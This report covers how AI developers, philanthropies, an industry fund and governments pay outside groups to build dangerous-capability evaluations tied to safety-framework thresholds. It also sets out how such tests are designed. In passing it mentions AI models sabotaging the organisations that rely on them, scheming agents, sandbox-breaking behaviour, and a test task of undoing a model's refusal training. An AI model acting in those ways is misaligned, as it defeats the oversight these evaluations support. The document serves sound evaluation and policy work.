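# Funding outside organisations to build the capability evaluations that AI safety frameworks rely on

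## Capability thresholds and why outsiders are paid to test for them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Several have published safety frameworks, policies in which they name the capabilities they watch for and set out what they will do when a model has them. University groups, specialist firms and nonprofits outside the companies build some of the tests that inform these decisions. AI developers, philanthropies, an industry forum and governments fund this work.

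Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, and other developers followed with similar documents. Sixteen companies signed a set of frontier safety commitments around a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

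### How the if-then logic works

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, described the logic of these frameworks in a request for proposals in early 2025. The developer makes an "if-then commitment" to take a specific action, such as tightening security or pausing the training of stronger models, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on such a promise. Someone who thinks models will never be much help to a weapon-maker can promise to act if one is, because they expect never to have to.

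A commitment of this sort has four parts: a named capability, a threshold (the level at which the capability calls for action), evidence on whether a model has reached it, and a response. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had them in their plainest form. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had put a stronger set of safeguards in place, called ASL-3, and had confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stronger. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the original policy to pause if it could not get the safeguards ready in time.

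The response has been looser since a rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide measures.

The evidence is also less clearly defined, which matters more to anyone who builds tests. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to evaluations specified in advance. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Those reasons are fair, but they mean an outside group cannot look up in the policy what score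 its test would have to produce to change anything. The blogger thezvi made this complaint about Anthropic's newest model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. He agreed that the model had not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons, but wanted to know what higher number would have counted.

### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards (the reports a developer publishes with a model). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Under the policy's fuller definition, the model must significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree both to obtain or make a weapon and to deploy it. The weapon must also have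 serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, which include software filters that block dangerous exchanges, special access for vetted users, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and security controls.

A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic specifies in footnotes that the user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the expertise belongs to a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. The harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares the model's help with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so that help from later models doesn't become part of the baseline.

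The threshold for automated AI research is harder to define. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's benchmark for the second case is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which is growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because doubling the inputs to research may not double its results.

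The doubling must be relative to both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. In July 2026 the company added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level or slowed for other reasons.

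No fixed set of tasks can settle a question like that, because it concerns the pace of a whole company's research and only indirectly what one model can do. Anthropic's eventual decision supports this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

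The policy has one more threshold, for AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage the organisation relying on them. For this threshold, Anthropic looks at how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, uses two grades of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. In biology and chemistry, High means giving a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, which is close to CB-1. OpenAI wants safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

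Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures against it. The September 2025 edition covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company pairs the levels with early-warning evaluations, which are meant to give notice before a model reaches one.

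These definitions change. In 2026 alone, Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in April and July, and its novel weapons threshold in May. If a test takes a year to build, the definition it was built for may well have changed by the time it is ready.

### From a threshold to a test

A threat model links a threshold to a test by describing, step by step, how a capability could lead to a stated harm and who would cause it. In a threat model for CB-1, for example, a biology graduate with no laboratory experience might use a chatbot to plan, make and release a known pathogen.

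A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Cybench, for instance, is a collection of hacking puzzles, the hardest of which take people days to solve. A capability evaluation is the whole process of measuring what a model can do, including the benchmark, the test conditions, the grading and the reporting. Two teams can run Cybench on the same model and get different results if they allow it different tools and numbers of attempts.

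Much of that difference comes from elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. Coefficient Giving cites *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, in which fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points. Developers do not always make this effort. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed a year under its first policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

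Evaluators use tests to rule a capability out (show that a model lacks it) or rule it in (show that the model has it), and a benchmark that works for one purpose may be useless for the other. A model that fails the easier puzzles in Cybench, for example, is very unlikely to endanger well-defended systems. But solving every puzzle shows only a precursor of the ability to attack such systems because, as Coefficient Giving points out, the puzzles do not directly test whether a model can find the rare, previously unknown flaws that a top attacker would exploit. Coefficient Giving wants more tests that can rule a capability in, where a strong result would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. It expects this to take harder and more relevant tasks, determined attempts to find the upper limit of what the model can do, and close work with specialists in the field.

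Showing that a model is below a capability threshold takes less work than showing that it has crossed one, and this was enough while models were weak. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed a quick automated screen, tuned to miss as little as possible, followed by a slower examination led by human experts for any model the screen flagged. As models improve, the screen flags more of them, and more decisions depend on the slower examination. By February 2026 Anthropic was saying of its AI research threshold that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like.

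### Building, running and auditing

"Third-party evaluation" can mean at least three different jobs, and a developer that pays for one of them has not thereby bought the others.

Building a test means writing the tasks and the scoring rule, and usually adding some comparison with human performance. Anthropic had hired the firm Gryphon Scientific for work of this kind by early 2024. The people who build a test don't need access to an unreleased model.

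Running a test means applying it to a particular model, ideally before release. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the outside group Frontier Design and METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before it came out in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The people who run a test often didn't build it. For example, the British and American government institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 using some of the benchmarks that Coefficient Giving had paid for under an earlier call, including Cybench and the biology benchmark LAB-Bench.

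An audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Anthropic says that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass with poor tests as long as it ran them on schedule.

Some outside work falls between running tests and auditing. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's reasoning with access to private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, are a newer arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists them separately from testing and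 auditing in his outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Most of the money in funding calls such as Coefficient Giving's goes to building tests and to research on how to test. These grants normally end when the benchmark is finished. Other people then decide whether to run it on an unreleased model, how hard to try to get the model's best performance, and whether to look at the score when deciding on the release.

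### Why pay outsiders at all

One reason to pay outsiders is their expertise. Coefficient Giving asks for tasks that challenge world-class human experts and take them days or more. Writing such a task, and telling a good answer from one that is only plausible, takes someone with about that level of expertise. In some fields the knowledge is also secret. Anthropic argued in 2024 that private firms and universities could develop the vast majority of tests, but some questions about national security involve classified material that only certain governments can handle.

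There are also too few good tests. In the same call, Coefficient Giving judged the existing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities inadequate. They covered only some of the risks and were often too easy, and models already scored near the maximum on several. Building replacements is slow and expensive, and a benchmark every developer can use is worth more to the public than one a single company keeps to itself.

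The third reason is that developers have an incentive to play down their own models' risks. Coefficient Giving says this directly, and Anthropic conceded much the same when it called testing under its own policy "insufficient" because the decisions lay with a single private company. Outsiders also have limited information. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote, in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that most such research happens inside the leading companies and that people elsewhere struggle to judge its pace. He added that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which made METR's work harder for others to check.

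Anthropic warned in 2024 that an outside testing scheme would achieve nothing of substance if it were easy to administer but measured safety badly, and would favour the richest companies if it were accurate but burdensome.

These reasons support different kinds of spending. Scarce expertise and a shortage of tests are good reasons to pay outsiders to build tests. The worry about incentives is much more about who runs the tests and interprets the results. A developer can take an excellent benchmark written by independent virologists, run it in-house without trying hard to elicit the model's capabilities, and decide for itself that the score falls short of the threshold.

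## The funding programmes and their terms

Since late 2023, funders have paid outside groups to build capability evaluations in five main ways. A philanthropy can publish a request for proposals and give grants to the strongest applicants. An evaluator or a government body can offer a bounty, a set rate for every task it accepts. Governments also buy evaluations under contract. A single developer can pay for tests that serve its own safety framework, and several developers can pool their money in a fund. The funding method affects how much money a team gets, how long it can work, who may use the finished test and whether the test has to match anyone's threshold.

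### Open grant calls

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran the largest of the programmes with published totals. In November 2023, it asked for benchmarks for agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and a program carries them out with tools such as a web browser. It expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of running models. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply, as could companies if they spent the money only on the project. Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after granting $25 million.

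Every project had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent acts on something outside itself, such as a virtual computer or the internet, and at least one agent's results on those tasks. Open Philanthropy preferred realistic tasks with serious consequences and a gradual scale of scores. It ruled out question-and-answer tests, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and randomised trials of people working with AI. Excluding those trials would have ruled out most uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. Uplift studies bear most directly on thresholds about help for novices, such as Anthropic's CB-1.

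Some of the $25 million went to questions other than dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether agents could replace people in common professions, and Coefficient Giving later acknowledged that the call had not focused solely on catastrophic risks. The funder had also considered whether harder benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but decided that the programme's benefits outweighed this risk.

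The successor call, in early 2025, covered fewer risks and more kinds of work. Coefficient Giving offered money for harder agent benchmarks, research on how to evaluate models, and better access and software for outside evaluators. The research could measure how much prompting and fine-tuning raise a score, or check whether a cheap test predicts the result of an expensive one. Work on access could include ways for a developer to prove a claim about a model without handing the model over. The call now also covered planning for uplift studies and for bounties to anyone who beats the score a company has reported for its own model.

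Coefficient Giving listed AI research, adapting to unfamiliar and hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and cyberattack as capabilities for the benchmarks to measure. Biological weapons were not on the list, and Coefficient Giving would consider a biology benchmark only if the applicant had a specific threat model showing that the capability was necessary for a catastrophe.

In its call, which has since closed, Coefficient Giving set no minimum or maximum grant but promised "substantial funding" for well-designed and ambitious proposals. Teams first sent an expression of interest, which was supposed to take no more than an hour, and could expect an answer within about three weeks. Coefficient Giving did not plan to give feedback on most expressions of interest. Teams that got through spent two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks. A grant investigator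 then worked through the plan and budget with them.

A call like this suits a funder who knows which risks matter but not how best to test for them, because the applicants supply the ideas. The grants can also be large enough to employ specialists for a year or more. The drawback is that the funder pays for a plan, and no developer has promised to use the result, although Cybench and LAB-Bench, both from the first call, did gain users.

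### A developer's own programme

Anthropic opened its own programme on 1 July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024). The company's announcement, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, lists three priority areas.

Anthropic's top priority was tests for the AI Safety Levels, the tiers of safeguards in its framework. It wanted evaluations of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models acting on their own; social manipulation; models with dangerous goals; and other risks to national security. The second area, advanced capabilities and safety in general, included tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks hard enough to challenge graduate students, tests in more languages, and checks on the filters that detect harmful output.

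The third area was tools and methods. Anthropic had found that writing a strong evaluation takes expertise in the subject and experience with code and AI, and that few people have both. It therefore offered to fund software that would let subject experts such as virologists build evaluations without programming. It also wanted collections of graded answers for checking whether a model can mark other models' work reliably. For uplift studies, it hoped to run regular trials with thousands of participants, and it would pay for the recruitment networks and software these trials need.

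Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and offers "a range of funding options tailored to the needs and stage of each project". The announcement page still invited proposals in October 2026. It describes what Anthropic wants but gives no budget, grant size or duration. It also names no recipients, so applicants can't see what a successful proposal looks like.

The wish list also no longer matches the framework it was written to support. It includes cyberattack and social manipulation, but neither is among the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy. A group could therefore build the cyber test that Anthropic asked for in 2024 even though no threshold depends on it.

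Even so, a developer has advantages over other funders because it knows what evidence would help it decide about a threshold and can run draft tests on its unreleased models. Anthropic says that an evaluation usually needs several rounds of revision, and it offers grantees help from its specialists, including the Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities. But when a developer is the funder, it also chooses which tests of its own products get built.

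### The developers' pooled fund

A pooled fund takes some of that choice away from any single company. The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at more than $10 million. The Forum is an industry body for the developers of the most advanced models. Its four founding companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, contributed to the fund, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first.

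In April 2024 the fund awarded its first round of grants to researchers it had approached, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains. The grants were for new ways of evaluating models, including benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. Safety frameworks need much of their evidence before deployment, so a grantee could develop a test on a deployed model but would depend on someone else to run it on one that had not yet been deployed.

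The fund is known to have produced two benchmarks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, both were complete by June 2025, six months before the Forum announced the second round of grantees, so they probably came from the first round. The nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and microscope images. It was already available to safety teams, regulators and academics. The firm Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, arranged by the steps an attacker would take. These had not yet been released, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, were also funding a large laboratory uplift study.

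The second round was an open competition with three calls. Two, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) and its *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024), opened on 18 November 2024 and closed on 20 January 2025. They offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for up to a year, and the fund aimed to support eight to ten projects across both subjects. The third, *RFP: AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), ran from 16 December to 31 January, with a maximum of $500,000 and the same time limit. Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could apply. The fund also offered to pass strong applications to other philanthropists if the applicants agreed.

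Capability evaluation was only part of the work these calls covered. In biosecurity, the AI Safety Fund wanted tests of whether models could help someone obtain a pathogen, use biological design software or hide a weapons project from the companies supplying it. It also wanted methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, which is work on safeguards. The cybersecurity call was closer to what frameworks need. It covered benchmarks of models' ability to find and exploit new vulnerabilities, and uplift studies that compare AI with other help, such as internet access or expert coaching. Much of the agent call covered other topics, such as proving an agent's identity and marking AI-generated images.

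Reviewers judged all three sets of proposals on eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. To be relevant, research had to apply directly to the most advanced models. Under accessibility, the AI Safety Fund preferred open-source products unless open release would be dangerous. None of the criteria concerned capability thresholds or developers' frameworks, even though four developers were helping to pay, so a team could score well on all eight without knowing which decision its test would inform.

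More than 100 proposals came in, and 11 grantees shared just over $5 million, or about $455,000 each on average. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed in December 2025, almost 11 months after the first deadline. It gives only the project titles, and going by those, five of the 11 measure dangerous capabilities or build the means to do so:

- SecureBio is building evaluations of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
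- FutureHouse is writing benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.
- Nemesys Insights is combining a benchmark with an uplift study on "ICS", which in security usually means industrial control systems.
- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

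Two more projects could count as tests of either a model's capabilities or its safeguards. Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biosecurity, and FAR.AI is quantifying what it calls the "Safety-Adversary Gap" in language models.

Of the other four, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, and the California Institute of Technology is developing a detector for a class of protein-based threats. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on the oversight of networks of agents, and the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of agents. This may be useful safety research, but it would not show whether a developer's model had crossed a threshold, so only roughly half the round counts as industry spending on threshold tests.

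The Frontier Model Forum took over management of the fund between the calls and the awards, after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The calls had described the fund as independent of its funders, but the Forum, which now manages it, was founded by the four developers. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security.

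Pooled funding works well for a test that every developer needs but none wants to pay for alone, such as the virology questions. This fund's terms suit a compact benchmark better than a long programme. A year is a short time for a team to recruit specialists, write the questions, collect human scores and revise, and the grant does not provide for keeping the test difficult afterwards.

### Bounties for single tasks

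METR has bought tasks one at a time. Its early post *Bounty* asked for ideas, detailed specifications and finished tasks that would take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally more than 20 in some cases. METR later paid $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a 20-hour task earned $6,000, with more for especially valuable tasks. By the time it stopped taking submissions in November 2024, it had paid out over $100,000, enough for about 17 tasks of 20 hours each at the standard rate.

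Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried a bounty in the same autumn. It wanted tests of what models can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted scaffolding, the tools and prompts that help an agent perform at its best. Individuals and organisations submitted designs by mid-December. Those whose designs passed received £2,000 for computing costs, built the evaluation with feedback from the institute and handed it in by 15 March 2025. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task.

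METR paid according to the length of the task, however long it took to build, which encouraged people to find long tasks that they could build quickly. The British institute paid for the hours spent building, so it had to judge whether those hours were reasonable.

With either rate, the buyer pays in full only for work it accepts, so contributors carry most of the risk. The buyer can also reach security engineers who would never apply for a $300,000 grant. But it has to check every submission, because a bug or loophole in a task can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Checking a bad task takes roughly as much work as checking a good one.

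Both buyers later used contracts. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* closed the programme to new submissions indefinitely and invited people to build tasks as contractors. The British institute had attracted enough interest to extend its first deadline by two weeks, yet its next large purchase on record was a contract with a single supplier. These two cases are consistent with the idea that a buyer who needs a whole suite of tests does better with people it can keep working with, but they don't show that bounties fail.

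Writing the task is also only part of the cost, because a model's score means little without a human baseline, the score of people of known skill on the same task. METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour for setting such baselines, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, one person's attempt at a 20-hour task would cost $2,000 to $5,000, compared with the $6,000 bounty for writing it. With three attempts, each task would cost $12,000 to $21,000 in total. A $500,000 grant would pay for 23 to 41 of these tasks, before any spending on management, checking or computing.

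### Government contracts

In July 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, hired Rethink Priorities UK for £5 million to provide research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The award notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), shows 18 bids, 13 from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The final value was twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million, and would have paid for more than 300 tasks at the top of the bounty's usual range.

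The department offered this contract through an existing government purchasing system for AI services and did not advertise it openly. In practice, that system limits bidding to suppliers who have already registered. A university group that had just built a good benchmark could easily have missed the contract.

The European Commission's tender was open and covered more risks. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, wanted outside help in assessing those models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* gives the total as €9,080,000, split into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, meaning harms to society more broadly. The sixth is for software that runs agents through different kinds of benchmarks. Bids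 were due on 25 August 2025, and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

The European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* covers work that starts earlier and continues longer than the work under a typical benchmark grant. Contractors on the five risk lots hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They then build new evaluations, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing and reporting risk. The AI Office can also order red-teaming and uplift studies when it needs them, and it receives regular briefings on new models and methods.

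The new evaluations will be private to the Commission. This helps keep the questions out of the data that developers train models on, but it also means that developers can't use the tests for their own frameworks. The Commission, which is paying for the tests, can act on the results itself under the AI Act by asking a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

The nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that a group it leads had won the weapons lot, which runs for three years. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and the evaluation firm Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group and its collaborators are doing the sociotechnical work.

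These are modest sums for what the Commission wants. If the six lots were equal, which they need not be, each would be worth about €1.5 million. The six organisations on the weapons lot would then share €500,000 a year. The group can take on this much work partly because some of the tests already exist. SecureBio will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, and add new evaluations and human baselines where there are gaps (SecureBio, 2026).

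Governments announced further spending in 2026. On 7 July the European Commission promised a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity that would cover cybersecurity and begin work in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, the procurement notice *Centre for AI Measurement*, on Find a Tender, records a £10.5 million award to the National Physical Laboratory for the four years from April 2026. The award was made without competition, on the grounds that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. It is unclear whether the centre will test for dangerous capabilities.

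Contracts suit a buyer who knows what it needs, wants to keep the tests secret and expects to revise them. But contracts are harder for newcomers to win than grants, and the buyer decides what to study. If the AI Office's risk model leaves out an important route to harm, its contractors have less freedom than grantees to study it.

### The programmes side by side

In the table below, a dash marks a term or product that the funder did not give in its call, notice or announcement.

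| Programme | Date | Money | Who could apply | Duration | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, agent benchmarks | November 2023 to July 2024 | $25 million in all; $300,000 to $3 million expected per grant | Anyone, including companies for restricted projects | 6 months to 2 years | Cybench, LAB-Bench and others |
| Coefficient Giving, capability evaluations | Opened early 2025, now closed | – | Open call | – | – |
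| Anthropic, third-party evaluations | From July 2024; still inviting proposals in October 2026 | – | Third-party organisations | Rolling applications | – |
| AI Safety Fund, first round | April 2024 | Part of a fund of over $10 million | Invited researchers | – | Virology Capabilities Test and a bacterial threat benchmark (probably this round) |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Calls from November 2024; grantees announced December 2025 | Over $5 million in all; $350,000 to $600,000 each, or up to $500,000 for agents | Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers, mission-driven companies | 1 year at most | 11 projects, at least five on capabilities |
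| METR, task bounty | Closed November 2024 | $300 per hour of task length; over $100,000 paid | Open to anyone with a suitable task | Per task | Tasks for METR's own suite |
| AI Security Institute, bounty | Late 2024 to March 2025 | £2,000 for computing, then £3,000 to £15,000 per task | Individuals and organisations | About 3 months from the design deadline | – |
| DSIT, cyber and autonomy contract | July 2025 | £5 million | Suppliers in a government purchasing system | – | – |
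| European Commission, AI safety tender | Bids due August 2025; first winners public by February 2026 | €9.08 million over six lots | Open tender | 3 years for the weapons lot | Private evaluations, in progress |

There are many funders, but they often fund the same few organisations, especially in biology. SecureBio has received money from the AI Safety Fund, apparently in both rounds, shares in the Commission's contract and, by its own account, won an earlier award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nemesys Insights has a similar record with the fund and the Commission, and FAR.AI has won money from both. A new programme in this field may have to compete for people who are already working on tests for other funders.

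Where specialists are scarce, a larger prize or another open call will mostly move them from one project to another, and a funder may get more from a long contract that lets a group train new staff. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the British contract alone drew 18 bids, and many hacking tasks can be scored automatically, so bounties and open competitions can reach more people and their entries are easier to check.

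## Turning a threshold into an evaluation worth funding

Before a funder pays for a capability evaluation, the applicants should be able to explain why a developer could learn anything about a threshold from a score on their tasks. Suppose a team wants to test for a threshold like Anthropic's CB-1, which concerns helping people with basic technical training to make and use a known biological weapon. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of steps for getting from such a danger to a test. The paper, written at the evaluation firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), uses a cyberattack as its example, but the steps suit biology as well.

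### From the wording to a threat model

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision the result will inform, and ask whether the score alone will settle it or experts will weigh the score with other evidence. For CB-1, the decision is whether a model needs the ASL-3 protections, and a developer's specialists would probably consider many results together. The team should therefore plan to report which tasks the model solved and how, as well as its total score.

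Next, the team examines each part of the threshold. Anthropic's definition specifies the user and the kind of weapon. The requirement that the model's help be "significant" is harder to turn into a test, because the team has to decide what the person would use without the model, perhaps textbooks and a search engine, and how large an improvement counts as significant.

The threat model then describes a person and a route to harm. For instance, the biology graduate with no laboratory experience acts alone and consults a chatbot at four stages: planning, getting materials, production and release. Gekker and colleagues call a concrete version like this a risk scenario, and they use the decision to limit how many scenarios a team must write. Their decision-maker cares only about its own country in the coming year, so the team can skip an attack on a nuclear plant if the country has none. A team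 working on CB-1 can likewise leave out government weapons programmes and new pathogens.

### Finding the steps where attackers fail

A model's help matters most at the stages where people now fail. Suppose a task has four stages, and an unaided graduate has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first two, a 10% chance at the third and a 50% chance at the fourth. These figures are invented, and we assume the chances are independent. The graduate's chance of getting through all four is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 4%. A model that guarantees success at one of the 90% stages raises this only to 4.5%, while a model that improves the 10% stage to 50% raises it to about 20%.

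This is why Anthropic told applicants in 2024 that their biology and chemistry tests should target the correct "uplift bottlenecks". Gekker and colleagues recommend testing capabilities that remove a bottleneck, cover the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale, and leaving out skills the attacker already has. The attackers in their example are software developers who work at the infrastructure they attack, so a test of general programming would add little. Gekker and colleagues instead test for the ability to move from one machine to another inside the network.

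A biology graduate already knows textbook biology but probably lacks practical experience, including the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. Anthropic's 2024 wish list included laboratory troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge people pick up only by apprenticeship in a laboratory, but it listed both under advanced science rather than weapons. The team would still need evidence that novices get stuck because they lack this experience, for example from scientists who train them.

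### Choosing tasks, and two proxies that fail

The team can't test a model by asking it to help make a weapon, so it needs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. METR's *Desiderata*, its guidance for people writing tasks for its bounty, requires that no task involve anything dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. METR also prefers tasks that look harmless, because a model may refuse an alarming one and the evaluator would then learn nothing about its ability. A task writer can often identify the underlying skill and test it in a harmless setting. One of METR's examples tests the skill of undoing a model's training to refuse, using a model that refuses to discuss mathematics instead of one that refuses to help with crimes.

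The biology team could do this with records of failed experiments on harmless organisms. The model would see what a beginner did and what went wrong, then name the cause and suggest what to try next. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends that each task have a known, well-defined solution and no easier one, so the team should use failures whose cause scientists later established. The team should also check that nobody can guess the answer from the problem's wording.

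The team might consider two cheaper proxies. One is a general science exam such as GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions. It covers far more than biology, and it doesn't test the practical work that the attacker in the threat model is stuck on. According to Coefficient Giving, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7% on it, against 69.7% for people with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited. If the exam measured CB-1, o3 would have easily crossed the threshold. Some cybersecurity evaluations are also too general. Gekker and colleagues point out that evaluators have often used puzzles from CSAW, a student hacking contest, although some of them test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze.

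The other tempting proxy, a multiple-choice quiz on dangerous pathogens, covers the right subject but is too easy. With four options per question, blind guessing scores 25%, and a model can do much better by ruling out implausible answers. Gekker and colleagues criticise WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, for giving a correct answer the same mark whether the model guessed, eliminated the other options or fully understood the subject. A model that fails the quiz probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that passes may only have recalled facts that the graduate could have looked up. By 2024, Anthropic had found that most of the time, when a model did well on a safety test, experts looked again and decided that a high score on that version was not enough to worry them.

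Anthropic therefore advises applicants to write one to five tasks, run a model on them and read all its output before writing more. Open-ended answers also need reliable marking. The biology team would need to do what Anthropic recommends for its grants on a different subject, AI and wellbeing: check automated graders against human experts, report how often the two agree and consider marking with a different model from the one under test.

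### Human scores and the deciding numbers

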